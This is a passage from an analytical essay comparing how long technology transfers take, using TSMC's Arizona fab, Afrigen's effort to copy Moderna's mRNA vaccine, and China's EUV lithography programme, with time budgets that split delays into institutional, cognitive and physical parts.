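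In Arizona, TSMC could not copy everything about its plants in Taiwan. Those plants run their own gas systems, but the Arizona fab relies on an outside supplier, Linde. In 2025 an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's profit fell from about $140 million in one quarter to $1.4 million in the next, though the outage may not have been the only cause.

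*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, has the best-known estimate of how fast chip makers learn. Using data on seven generations of DRAM, they found that a firm's costs fell by about 20 percent each time its cumulative output doubled. Costs therefore halve after about three doublings, when cumulative output is eight times its starting level. A firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, and it learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones.

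If one firm had made all the chips of a certain kind so far, a newcomer would start with the equivalent of a third of that firm's experience, and its costs would be about 40 percent higher than the firm's. A second plant built by the original firm would start with as much of the firm's experience as the firm could transfer to it. These estimates relate costs to the number of chips made, but a plant that processed the same number of wafers without experimenting would probably learn less.

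Random variation in yield can also hide the effect of an experimental change. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) used data from five plants to estimate how often this happens. In four of the five, an experiment had more than a 20 percent chance of missing a 3 percent improvement in yield. When a cycle takes three months, repeating an experiment to find a missed improvement takes another three. A company that copies a mature process can avoid many of these experiments.

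TSMC's first American plant, WaferTech, shows that a transfer can go badly even when the company knows the process. TSMC founded it in Washington State in 1996 with three of its customers. Nearly every cost was higher than expected, and the plant's managers did not work well with headquarters. Patel and colleagues write that operations took four years to return to normal, and that profit margins on identical products remained 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, recalled cost problems, people problems and cultural problems, but did not mention trouble with the process.

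TSMC sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to Arizona on three-year postings. They brought the tacit knowledge with them, which is probably a large part of why the plant needed so few learning cycles. But their postings are now ending, and there are few experienced local people to replace them. Engineers, unlike documents, can be sent to only one site at a time, and Patel and colleagues think a further plant in the Middle East might have competed with Arizona for the same ones.

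### A time budget for Arizona

The budget runs from the announcement in May 2020 to November 2024, the middle of the quarter in which volume production began.

| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to April 2021 | Permits, finance and plans for the building | 11 | 5–11 | 0–6 | 0 |
| April 2021 to April 2024 | Construction and installation of machines | 36 | 6–22 | 0 | 14–30 |
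| April to November 2024 | Trial wafers and acceptable yield (production ramp) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 54 | 11–33 | 0–6 | 21–37 |

The 6 institutional months in the second row are about half of Arizona's lag behind Kumamoto after construction started. This assumes that the harder process caused the rest. The 22 months are Arizona's 43 months from construction to volume production minus the Taiwanese average of 21 in the 2010s. This difference is probably too high, because the Taiwanese average covers older and simpler fabs and may only count the time to first production. The split in the first row is a guess.

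On these figures, the institutional part was 20 to 61 percent of the total and the physical part was 39 to 69 percent. The cognitive part was at most 11 percent, nearly all of it spent designing the building. These figures leave out the months before the announcement, when TSMC and the American government were discussing whether to build the plant.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also said that developing a new technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. By his account, building and ramping alone take three to five years, so already having the process seems to save about two years. Development itself may take much longer than two years, because a company can start building a fab before the process is finished. TSMC is the industry's most experienced manufacturer, so a newcomer would probably need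 longer for every stage.

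## Copying an mRNA vaccine in South Africa

Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, set out in 2021 to copy Moderna's Covid vaccine. It had no help like the recipe and more than 1,000 engineers that TSMC could send to Arizona. Afrigen made a laboratory version within about seven months. Almost five years after starting, it received permission to make material for early human trials, but it still had no licensed vaccine.

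Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine uses it to make a person's cells produce a piece of a virus, which prepares the immune system to recognise the virus. To make a Covid vaccine, a laboratory first grows a plasmid, a ring of DNA that holds the code for the virus's spike protein. It uses this DNA as a template for the mRNA, purifies the result, and mixes it with lipids (fats) that enclose it in tiny particles and carry it into cells. A plant then fills the vials. Laboratories can make the mRNA within weeks by fairly standard methods. The particles are harder to make, because they depend on the ratio of the lipids and the mixing conditions, and a process that works in a few millilitres may need changes before it works in a litre. Proving that the product is safe and effective usually takes longer than any of these steps.

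### A laboratory version in seven months

On 21 June 2021, when most Covid vaccines were going to richer countries, the World Health Organization (WHO) chose Afrigen to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Biovac, a partly state-owned company also in Cape Town, would be the first of these manufacturers, and the group later grew to 15. The Medicines Patent Pool, a foundation in Geneva, would handle the money and the contracts.

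For *'Our project, your problem?'* (2024), Herder and Benavides interviewed 35 people connected with the programme. Petro Terblanche, Afrigen's chief executive, told them that the original budget assumed an established manufacturer would hand over its technology, but none would. "They didn't even want to talk," she said. In September 2021, after talks with Moderna had led nowhere, WHO decided to copy its vaccine anyway (Reuters, *WHO-backed vaccine hub for Africa to copy Moderna Covid-19 shot*, 2021). There was more public information about Moderna's vaccine than about Pfizer's, and Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic.

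Laboratory work began in late September, according to Nature's *South African scientists copy Moderna’s COVID vaccine* (2022). A team at the University of the Witwatersrand started from the vaccine's genetic sequence, which Stanford researchers had posted online that March. The team made the mRNA in ten weeks, despite late deliveries of raw materials, and sent it to Afrigen in early December. Afrigen enclosed the mRNA in lipids using an off-the-shelf machine bought from a Canadian company that also sold a ready-made lipid mixture. Afrigen's scientific director, Caryn Fenner, told Herder and Benavides that the machine was not very difficult to use, although others had warned Afrigen about this step.

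The news came out on 3 February 2022, seven and a half months after WHO chose Afrigen and a little over four months after the laboratory work began. Herder and Benavides give six months, which fits the time from WHO's choice to the finished vaccine if Afrigen finished it around the end of 2021. The journalist Kerry Cullinan gives two months, close to the time the university spent on the mRNA.

Terblanche told Cullinan (2022), in *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine*, that her scientists had worked forward from the sequence rather than taking Moderna's product apart. They did not know Moderna's lipid ratios or mixing conditions, so Afrigen could not yet show that its vaccine was equivalent to Moderna's, although the mRNA was the same.

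Moderna had done the corresponding work much faster. It finished its first batch for human trials 25 days after choosing the sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose on day 63, according to Lonza (2020). Moderna already had a working plant and had tested other mRNA vaccines in people. Neither company spent long on the design, but Afrigen had almost nothing ready for the next stage.

### From a laboratory sample to a certified plant

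To get a licence, a vaccine maker with a working sample still has to make larger volumes under good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure that every batch meets the same standard. It also has to show, first in animals and then in several phases of human trials, that the vaccine is safe and works. In February 2022, WHO expected the copy to be ready for its first human trial by the end of November that year.

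Medicines Patent Pool's *mRNA Technology Transfer Programme* (2023) gives dates for the scale-up. The vaccine had produced an immune response in mice by July 2022. Afrigen made mRNA in reactions of 10 millilitres by October, 100 millilitres by December and one litre, the target for early human trials, by April 2023, a hundredfold increase in six months. In May, tests in hamsters showed that the vaccine was safe and protected them. Medicines Patent Pool had no reason to dwell on failures in its brochure, but these dates do not suggest that the scientists were stuck.

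Afrigen had trouble getting supplies. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Afrigen presents Advances in mRNA Vaccine Technology for Global Health* mentions long waits for equipment and disposable parts, a shortage of GMP-grade raw materials and little local support from suppliers. Afrigen also switched to a different mixing machine for larger volumes, because it was simpler and would cost poorer manufacturers less to run.

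WHO officially opened the facility in April 2023. In November 2024, Afrigen expected to receive its GMP certificate within a year (Cullinan, 2024, *Sustainability is the Focus of WHO’s mRNA Vaccine Programme*), and Terblanche called 2025 "our GMP certification year" (Forbes Africa, 2025, *Shots of Strategy*). The South African regulator awarded the certificate in May 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *‘Failure was Never an Option’*). That was 59 months after WHO chose Afrigen, though people at the ceremony spoke of four years. It was also 42 months after the date by which WHO had expected a vaccine to be ready for trials.

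The certificate covers only material for the first two phases of human trials, according to Afrigen (2026). Neither account of the award mentions a human trial of the Covid vaccine, and Afrigen may never run one. ContagionLive reports that the company has a $6.2 million grant to take a Rift Valley fever vaccine through its first human trial.

The transfer from Afrigen to Biovac was slow too. The Medicines Patent Pool signed an agreement with Biovac on 4 August 2022, according to its *Technology Transfer Agreement Amendment 01* (2025), but the work began only a year later. The Pool also set up its own unit to manage transfers. Amin Khan of Afrigen objected, telling Herder and Benavides that such a group has to work in the plant that is sending the technology. His concern was tacit knowledge, which staff in a Geneva office were unlikely to have.

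Donors had committed $117 million to the whole programme by the time of Herder and Benavides's study, of which $89 million had arrived. Some of the money came with conditions. Germany, for example, paid for a post at Afrigen but accepted only German or French candidates, and Afrigen could not fill it.

Patents were also a threat, because companies and universities had filed many new mRNA applications in the partner countries since 2020. Afrigen had to pay for its own legal advice on whether it could operate without infringing patents. But it is hard to show that patents delayed the project by even a month.

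Meanwhile, demand for Covid shots had slowed across the world by September 2022 (Taipei Times, 2022). By November 2024, few countries wanted the vaccine that the network had set out to make, and Martin Friede, the WHO official in charge, was asking how its manufacturers could stay in business. Afrigen and its partners turned to other diseases. The later part of the 59 months may therefore have been much longer than the work required, because the project had lost its original purpose.

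### What Moderna's full help achieved at Lonza

On 1 May 2020 Moderna signed a ten-year agreement with Lonza, a Swiss company that makes drugs for other firms. Lonza began small-scale production in New Hampshire in July, according to GEN's *Automation a Key Focus for Moderna’s COVID-19 Vaccine Contractor*. It made its first commercial batch there in November, about six and a half months after the agreement (Kresge 2020, *Moderna has never distributed a product before*). In Visp, Switzerland, the first of three larger lines started about eight months after the agreement. Lonza expected that line's first batch by the end of January 2021, at nine months (Miller 2021).

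Moderna supplied the process, and Lonza copied its core design and scaled it up, so nobody had to search for the lipid ratios. Lonza had experienced staff and said it had supported more than 50 approvals of commercial drugs. Even so, it was short of people. It was still hiring some of the 200 workers for Visp in October 2020, and CPHI Online's *New Moderna agreement will double vaccine drug substance production at Visp* mentions that Lonza later recruited temporary staff from the food company Nestlé.

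The buildings were partly ready. Lonza had started its biotechnology campus at Visp in 2017, according to House of Switzerland, and put the new lines into a 2,000-square-metre space there. That space was still a construction site in October 2020. Swissinfo's *Swiss factory rushes to prepare for Moderna Covid-19 vaccine* (2020) described three teams working on it around the clock. Equipment that usually took 12 months to arrive came in four or five months, after Lonza's chief executive called the heads of the suppliers.

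The head of the Visp site said that such a project normally took two years. That figure presumably assumes the customer's full cooperation, which a contract manufacturer normally has. If so, the 16 months that Lonza saved at Visp came from urgency and money, not from Moderna's knowledge. Faster deliveries alone could explain seven or eight of those months.

Lonza's next expansion gives a rough idea of the minimum delay. According to Lonza (2021), the company agreed in April 2021 to install three more lines at Visp, with the same capacity as the first three, and expected them to be running in early 2022. It planned on 8 to 12 months even though it had already run the process at that site for months and had little left to learn.

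| | Lonza | Afrigen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2020 | June 2021 |
| First small-scale output | July 2020 | By February 2022 |
| First permission for the new plant | March 2021, for commercial supply | May 2026, for trial material |
| Months from start to permission | 10 | 59 |
| Money | $210 million for three lines | $117 million from donors for the whole programme |
| Buyer at the start | Moderna, for ten years | None |

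Swissmedic (2021), the Swiss regulator, gives the date of the permission for Visp. The 49-month difference greatly overstates the value of Moderna's help. Lonza spent nearly twice as much on three production lines as donors had committed to the whole mRNA programme. It also made only the active ingredient, while a Spanish company filled the vials and Moderna ran the human trials and applied for the licences. The trials took place while Lonza was building, so they did not add to its time.

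### A time budget that settles little

The time budget runs from WHO's choice of Afrigen to the GMP certificate. The project had not produced a licensed vaccine when last observed, so it is a censored case whose full length is unknown.

| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2021 | Talks with vaccine makers and first funds | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
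| September 2021 to February 2022 | A laboratory version | 4 | 0 | 2–4 | 0–2 |
| February 2022 to April 2023 | Scale-up to one litre | 15 | 0 | 5–15 | 0–10 |
| April 2023 to May 2026 | A clinical-grade plant and its certificate | 37 | 1–29 | 0–12 | 8–24 |
| Total | | 59 | 4–32 | 7–31 | 8–36 |

In the third row, the upper cognitive figure includes the whole scale-up as learning. The lower one excludes two thirds of that time, which is assumed to have been spent waiting for equipment, materials and animal tests. In the last row, the physical part ranges from Lonza's 8 months to the 24 months it considers normal. The 12 cognitive months allow for mistakes that an experienced partner would have prevented. Both the two thirds and the 12 months are guesses.

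Each of the three parts could account for anywhere from less than a sixth to more than half of the total. The ranges for the Soviet bomb and for Arizona were much narrower, because it was clearer what delayed those projects. In South Africa, the longest period, the 37 months before the certificate, also has the poorest public record.

### The dispute over what held the hub back

Many supporters of the hub blame the companies that refused to share. Prescrire's *An African covid-19 vaccine, despite foot-dragging by drug companies* (2022) argues that the industry's conduct may severely delay vaccination in Africa. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that experts had identified over 100 facilities able to make mRNA vaccines, eight of them in Africa. If those plants really were ready, they mainly lacked know-how and permission to use it.

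Friede told Cullinan in 2022 that the South Africans could have had their vaccine approved in 12 to 18 months if they had the technology and data of a company with an approved vaccine. Without them, he said, it would take at least three years, so by his estimate the refusal to share added at least 18 to 24 months. Friede was trying to persuade companies to share, so he had a reason to exaggerate the difference, but the project has turned out even slower than he predicted.

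However, his estimate combines cognitive and institutional savings in time. Moderna's process would have spared Afrigen some experiments, and Moderna's trial data might have let a regulator approve the copy with fewer trials of its own. Terblanche similarly thought in 2022 that her vaccine might reach the market the following year if it proved equivalent to Moderna's, but that satisfying the regulators could otherwise take another three years.

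Moderna said it had few people with the expertise to teach others. It let the French government give the hub some of its vaccine, according to the Taipei Times, while Pfizer refused a similar request. Instead of sharing its process, Moderna promised to build its own plant in Africa and estimated that this would take three years. Moderna already knew the process, yet its estimate was as long as Friede's minimum for the hub working without help. But the planned plant was much larger, and Moderna had an interest in making the job sound slow. In April 2024 it put the project on hold and said it had received no orders for Africa since 2022.

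People who stress regulation, money and buyers can point to that decision. They can also point to 2023, when the South African government bought pneumococcal vaccines from an Indian company instead of Biovac because they were cheaper. The Medicines Patent Pool said in November 2024 that the network needed about $200 million more, largely to bring all its manufacturers up to GMP standards. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reports that scientists, officials and industry leaders think success will depend less on building plants than on buyers, regulators, patient investors and technology transfer. Since technology transfer includes know-how, their view doesn't fully support either side.

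Biovac's cholera vaccine supports the second side more directly. The company got the technology from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea, which owns it, and a worldwide shortage since about 2022 has left plenty of demand. Biovac was already developing the vaccine in November 2024, but WSOC-TV's *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* reports that the company hopes for approval to start full production by late 2028, at least four years later. Cholera and mRNA vaccines are made by very different processes, so this example shows only that an owner's help does not guarantee speed.

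The two explanations may apply to different years. Missing know-how probably delayed the hub in 2021 and 2022, when its vaccine still had a potential market. After April 2023 the hub could make its vaccine at the volume needed for early trials, and money, supplies and certification seem the more likely causes of delay. Even with full help, the original plan might have failed. Friede's 12 to 18 months, counted from June 2021, would have ended between June and December 2022, when demand was already falling.

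Afrigen's batch records would be the most useful evidence on this question. If the company lacked know-how after April 2023, they should show batches that failed their tests and repeated changes to the recipe. If it was waiting for funds, equipment or an inspection by the regulator, they should show good batches, or long periods with no batches, during the wait.

A direct comparison with Moderna's vaccine would also help. Think Global Health describes a proposal for regulators to accept proof that two mRNA vaccines are equivalent instead of requiring full trials. If Afrigen's product passed such a test and the regulator still required full trials, the remaining delay would be institutional. If the product failed because its lipid particles differed from Moderna's, the refusal to share would look more important.

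A third test is to compare the other manufacturers in the network, which receive the same technology but have different owners, funds and customers. Brazil's Bio-Manguinhos makes vaccines for the public health service and said in 2024 that the Brazilian government would very possibly use its mRNA Covid vaccine. Kenya's state-owned BioVax cannot match the salaries that private companies pay. If the manufacturers with secure buyers get licences years before the others, know-how was probably not the main constraint. But Bio-Manguinhos is a poor test case because it was already developing its own mRNA technology.

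## China's effort to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

Afrigen could buy its mixing machine off the shelf, but export controls stop China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chip makers use for their most advanced products. China has therefore been trying to build its own since about 2019. Reports describe a prototype that produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. The project is another censored case because it is unfinished, and much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

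A lithography machine prints a circuit on a silicon wafer by projecting the pattern of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer details. The best machines of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Engineers call them immersion machines because they use a layer of water to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. VerWey (2024) writes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with EUV.

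### How the machine works and why only ASML sells it

Neither lamps nor lasers can produce EUV light directly. In machines made by ASML, a Dutch company, a laser turns tiny droplets of tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. According to *Making EUV*, ASML's own history of the technology (Hofman, 2022), the laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, twice each, and the plasma is about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

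Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors have more than 100 layers. They have to be so smooth that if one were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Moving tables, called stages, carry the wafer and the mask and have to line up each new pattern with those already on the wafer. The control system uses data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators.

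A working extreme ultraviolet lithography machine can still be useless to a factory if its light is too weak. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, manufacturers could start volume production when the light source reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour.

Laboratories and companies in the United States, Japan and Europe worked on EUV in the 1990s. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the Japanese makers Canon and Nikon struggled to produce commercial wafers reliably and at scale. ASML had customers who were willing to fund the years of work this took. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute to its EUV research and took stakes in the company.

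ASML also limited rivals' access to its suppliers. It bought Cymer, which made the light source, and owns 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes the mirrors and works only with ASML. Its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, so a rival has to replace much of the supplier industry as well as ASML itself.

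### ASML's own development time

| Year | Event at ASML |
|---|---|
| 1997 | EUV programme begins |
| 2001 | A small team starts to build a prototype |
| 2006 | First prototypes go to two research centres |
| 2008 | One of the centres makes the first full-field test chips |
| 2010 | First pre-production machine goes to Samsung |
| 2013 | First production machine |
| 2018 | Light source reaches 250 watts |
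| 2019 | First phones with EUV-made chips |
| 2020 | High-volume manufacturing |

ASML took 13 or 14 years to get from its first prototypes to volume use. The company told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, which would make it 18 or 19 years. Hofman's account is more detailed, and in it the team only started that year, so the shorter figure is better for comparison. Jos Benschop, who began the programme, once predicted volume production for 2006 and later admitted to being 13 years late.

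Zeiss solved the mirror problem early, though most people had expected it to be the hardest part. The light source then delayed the machines. It delivered 1 watt in 2010 and took eight more years to reach 250 watts. Customers also needed one or two chip generations to learn to use the machines, and the photoresists, masks and design software had to improve at the same time.

### The evidence for a Chinese prototype

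Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the main source on the Chinese programme. Two people with knowledge of the programme said a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made working chips when the article was published. The government aims to make working chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

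Reuters could check some of the surrounding facts in documents. Government papers describe a recruitment drive that began in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Patent records show that a team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Auction listings show older ASML equipment on sale in China as late as October 2025. These documents make it very likely that the effort is serious, but they do not show that the prototype exists or how well it works.

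van Gerven (2025), in *China’s EUV “breakthrough”?*, an editorial in a Dutch trade magazine, replied that hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they put their minds to it. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), a generally optimistic study of China's chip industry, also cites the Reuters article as an example of media reports that are not wholly reliable. It nevertheless counts about thirty organizations working on advanced lithography around Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the effort.

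In October 2026, Richard Yu, a Huawei executive director, officially confirmed to foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) notes that Huawei did not say when the equipment would appear, and WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) also treats the remark as confirming that the work was under way, not that it had produced a result. An earlier rumour that China had obtained an ASML EUV machine met with ridicule, according to Liu (2026) in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

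Two start-ups have made more specific claims. In the autumn of 2026, Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, runs for over 100 hours and consists of about 90 percent Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company displayed the source switched off, and probably measured its power at the plasma, before any mirror had collected the light. In November, EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million for its own light source. Its founder says the prototype can already help inspect chips and develop photoresists, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). Neither company claims to have a complete lithography machine.

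At ASML's ratio of power to output, 15 watts would expose about eight wafers an hour, even if all of it reached the wafer stage of the process. ASML went from 1 to 250 watts in eight years, doubling its power about once a year. Tom's Hardware gives up to 11 watts for the sources in ASML's machines in 2012, which implies a slower pace of about 16 months per doubling. At those rates, the four doublings from 15 to 250 watts would take four to five and a half years. Langdao says it needs three to five years to commercialize its source. But if only a quarter of its 15 watts survived collection, the source would need two more doublings.

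### What knowledge supplies and what China still has to make

Chinese engineers can learn from published research which approach worked, so they can skip many of ASML's dead ends without stealing anything. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before it turned to tin, and the company explains on its website that flattening each droplet before the main explosion increases the light. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published VerWey's study, describes the EUV research community as global, although ASML has a monopoly on the machines.

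Former ASML employees bring tacit knowledge, and Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. The recruits include recently retired engineers, who have fewer professional ties to protect. According to the same sources, some work under false names to hide their identities even from others in the laboratory.

About 100 recent graduates on the project also dismantle and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. Cameras film their desks, and they receive bonuses when they succeed. The work can teach them how parts fit together and what each has to do. Dismantling machines also provides parts for the prototype, which reportedly contains components salvaged from older ASML machines and export-restricted ones from Nikon and Canon. Salvaged parts can speed up the first machine by years but may not help with producing machines in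 volume.

These sources of knowledge are not enough to make a mirror. An engineer who measures a Zeiss mirror learns its shape and layers, but still has to work out how to polish and coat one as accurately, and needs instruments that can check the result. Zeiss says its mirrors take months to produce. If each attempt took four months and an institute needed ten attempts, one after another, the mirrors would take more than three years. Better understanding or several teams working in parallel could shorten this, but not to less than the time one attempt takes.

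Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. They credited an institute in Changchun with getting EUV light through the optical system, but said the optics still needed significant refinement.

Evidence about the older DUV machines is easier to check. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei, has a DUV machine on trial at SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the machine uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market, as TrendForce reports. If China's leading DUV machine still depends on German lenses, Chinese mirrors for the EUV machine, which is much harder to build, are unlikely to be ready for series production.

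### How export controls turn a purchase into a development project

In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept China from importing any EUV machines since. A Chinese chip maker that could have bought a machine for around $250 million would still have had to learn to use it, as TSMC and Samsung did, but would have had no reason to develop light sources and mirrors. Because the controls prevent Chinese firms from buying EUV machines from foreign vendors, as Samsung did, they have to develop the machines themselves, as ASML did.

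This makes the delay hard to classify, a problem that also arose with inventing around patents. The engineers' work is cognitive and physical, but government export controls made it necessary, and lifting them would let chip makers skip most of what remains. The institutional part is small if measured by how people spend their time, but it is most of the delay in *using* EUV if measured by how much time lifting the controls would save. Lifting them would not help China learn to make the machines, though, and might end the attempt.

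The controls have also given Chinese fabs more reason to use domestic machines. Toolmakers improve their machines by running wafers in real fabs, but Chinese fabs had avoided domestic lithography machines as long as they could buy better ones. A Chinese semiconductor executive said in 2023 that no chip maker had ever dared to use one. *Innovation under Pressure* says the American controls of October 2022 added "rocket fuel" to domestic toolmakers' attempts to get into leading fabs. It projects that by 2028 domestic machines could make up half of the equipment in every new Chinese fab, although lithography is the weakest area.

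By early 2026, Chinese chip makers had stockpiled about 343 ASML immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, enough to support 7 nm production for several years, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), which reports an American think tank's count. These machines can print very fine patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says one EUV exposure costs about as much as three DUV exposures and less than four.

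Mack's comparison assumes an ASML machine. If a Chinese EUV machine cost as much to buy and run but exposed a fifth as many wafers, each exposure would cost about as much as 15 on a DUV machine. Most fabs would prefer the DUV machines, unless the pattern was too fine for them or the government paid the difference. China could therefore have an EUV machine that makes working chips years before anyone wants to use it for production.

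### State money and coordination

ASML's suppliers invested in EUV only once they believed it would be profitable, whereas Chinese suppliers have the backing of a government that wants the machine regardless of early profits. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main state investment fund for semiconductors, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole industry. Another state fund, started in late 2025, is intended to raise up to 1 trillion yuan and invest for 15 to 20 years, about as long as ASML needed for EUV.

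Money can pay for several approaches at once. In addition to work on light sources like ASML's, researchers associated with Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, and others use an electrical discharge to help make the plasma. The discharge method is cheap enough for inspecting chips, but TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* argues that it would be far too expensive for production, and ASML chose the laser method because it offered more power. Parallel projects reduce the risk that one bad choice of light source will cause years of delay, but they help much less if every approach is held up by the lack of the same mirrors.

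Huawei does much of the coordinating. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Bernstein analyst calls it the project manager of the DUV effort, bringing together toolmakers, suppliers and fabs. Huawei has also invested in companies that develop lenses and light sources. But it has far less authority than Beria's committee had over the Soviet atomic bomb project. Other firms distrust its influence, and the ministry that oversees the Big Fund has opposed the officials who support Huawei. The fund's third phase was slow to spend because earlier corruption scandals had made officials cautious.

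### A provisional time budget

The budget runs from mid-2019, the year the recruitment drive began, to November 2026. The exact months are conventions, because Reuters dates the prototype only to "early 2025".

| Period | What the project was waiting for | Months | Institutional | Cognitive | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to March 2025 | Staff, parts and a first prototype | 68 | 6–18 | 10–52 | 10–52 |
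| March 2025 to November 2026 | Working chips (unfinished) | 20 | 0 | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| Total so far | | 88 | 6–18 | 10–72 | 10–72 |

The institutional delay is 6 months if it ended at the beginning of 2020, because ASML staff say Huawei's recruiters have approached them since about that year. It is 18 months if it ended in 2021, one of AI Futures Project's dates for the start of serious Chinese work on EUV. Neither figure counts the effect of the export controls. The minimum of 10 months each for the cognitive and physical parts of the first period is a guess. Each part could be from 11 to 82 percent of the total, because no public record shows whether the engineers were mostly looking for solutions or mostly waiting for parts.

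Without the institutional months, the Chinese prototype in the first row took 50 to 62 months. ASML took about 60, from 2001 to 2006, with what Hofman calls a small group and modest resources. China reportedly had thousands of engineers across its wider programme, experienced recruits and a finished design to copy, but its prototype achieved less than ASML's, which could print patterns and soon made test chips. If the unnamed sources are right about the dates, knowledge and money have so far roughly made up for the lack of suppliers.

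### What an unfinished project can show

The 88 months are only a lower bound on the total. A prototype doesn't show how much work is left, and ASML spent more years on the work after its prototype than on the work before it. The lack of news from Shenzhen is weak evidence of either success or failure, because a secret project would hide its failures and perhaps its successes. Announcements are more likely when they serve a purpose, and Korean experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suggest that China's may be meant to attract funding or to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

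Forecasts of success often seem to disagree more than they do because they use different end points. The official target of 2028 is for working chips from the prototype. ASML's customers made test chips two years after the first prototypes, so a Chinese team at the same pace would have made some in 2027. If test chips count as working chips, the target is not especially ambitious. AI Futures Project instead forecasts when EUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use for 5 nm chips. It judges the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC's EUV production in 2020 came 14 or 12 years after those machines, and adding the same interval to the date of the Shenzhen prototype gives 2037 to 2039. Counting from the start of each country's programme gives 2038 to 2044.

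These dates assume that China moves at ASML's speed. The table applies other speeds from earlier cases to the time after the prototype.

| China's time relative to ASML's | If the prototype equals ASML's of 2008 | If it equals ASML's of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent (a fast imitation in Mansfield's sample) | 2030 | 2031 |
| 70 percent (Mansfield's average) | 2033 | 2035 |
| 100 percent | 2037 | 2039 |
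| 115 percent (the Soviet bomb) | 2039 | 2041 |

The second row is probably optimistic for China, because Mansfield's imitators could buy equipment and components from ordinary suppliers and most of his figures come from imitations that succeeded. The matching years are also uncertain, because a machine that only produces light may be less advanced than ASML's were in 2006. If so, every date would be later.

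### The arguments for an early and a late success

The best reason to expect an early success is that China may not have to repeat much of ASML's work on the light source. ASML spent eight of its 14 years raising the source's power. Chinese engineers already know that a source using tin and a laser can be made powerful enough, and some of them helped build the original. If they could avoid most of those eight years, and the mirrors were ready in time, volume use in the early 2030s would be possible. A government worried about AI chips might also accept a slow, expensive machine that no commercial buyer would have taken from ASML. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the task was "technically feasible" and "just a question of timeline".

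The argument for a late success is that the mirrors may take China longer than the light source. ASML could concentrate on the source because Zeiss, which led the world in optics before work on EUV began, had already provided the mirrors. In China, solving the source problem quickly might bring the finish forward very little. Chinese fabs also have less experience than TSMC in telling whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step, so each learning cycle takes longer. Domestic producers supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist even for DUV machines. The Korean experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

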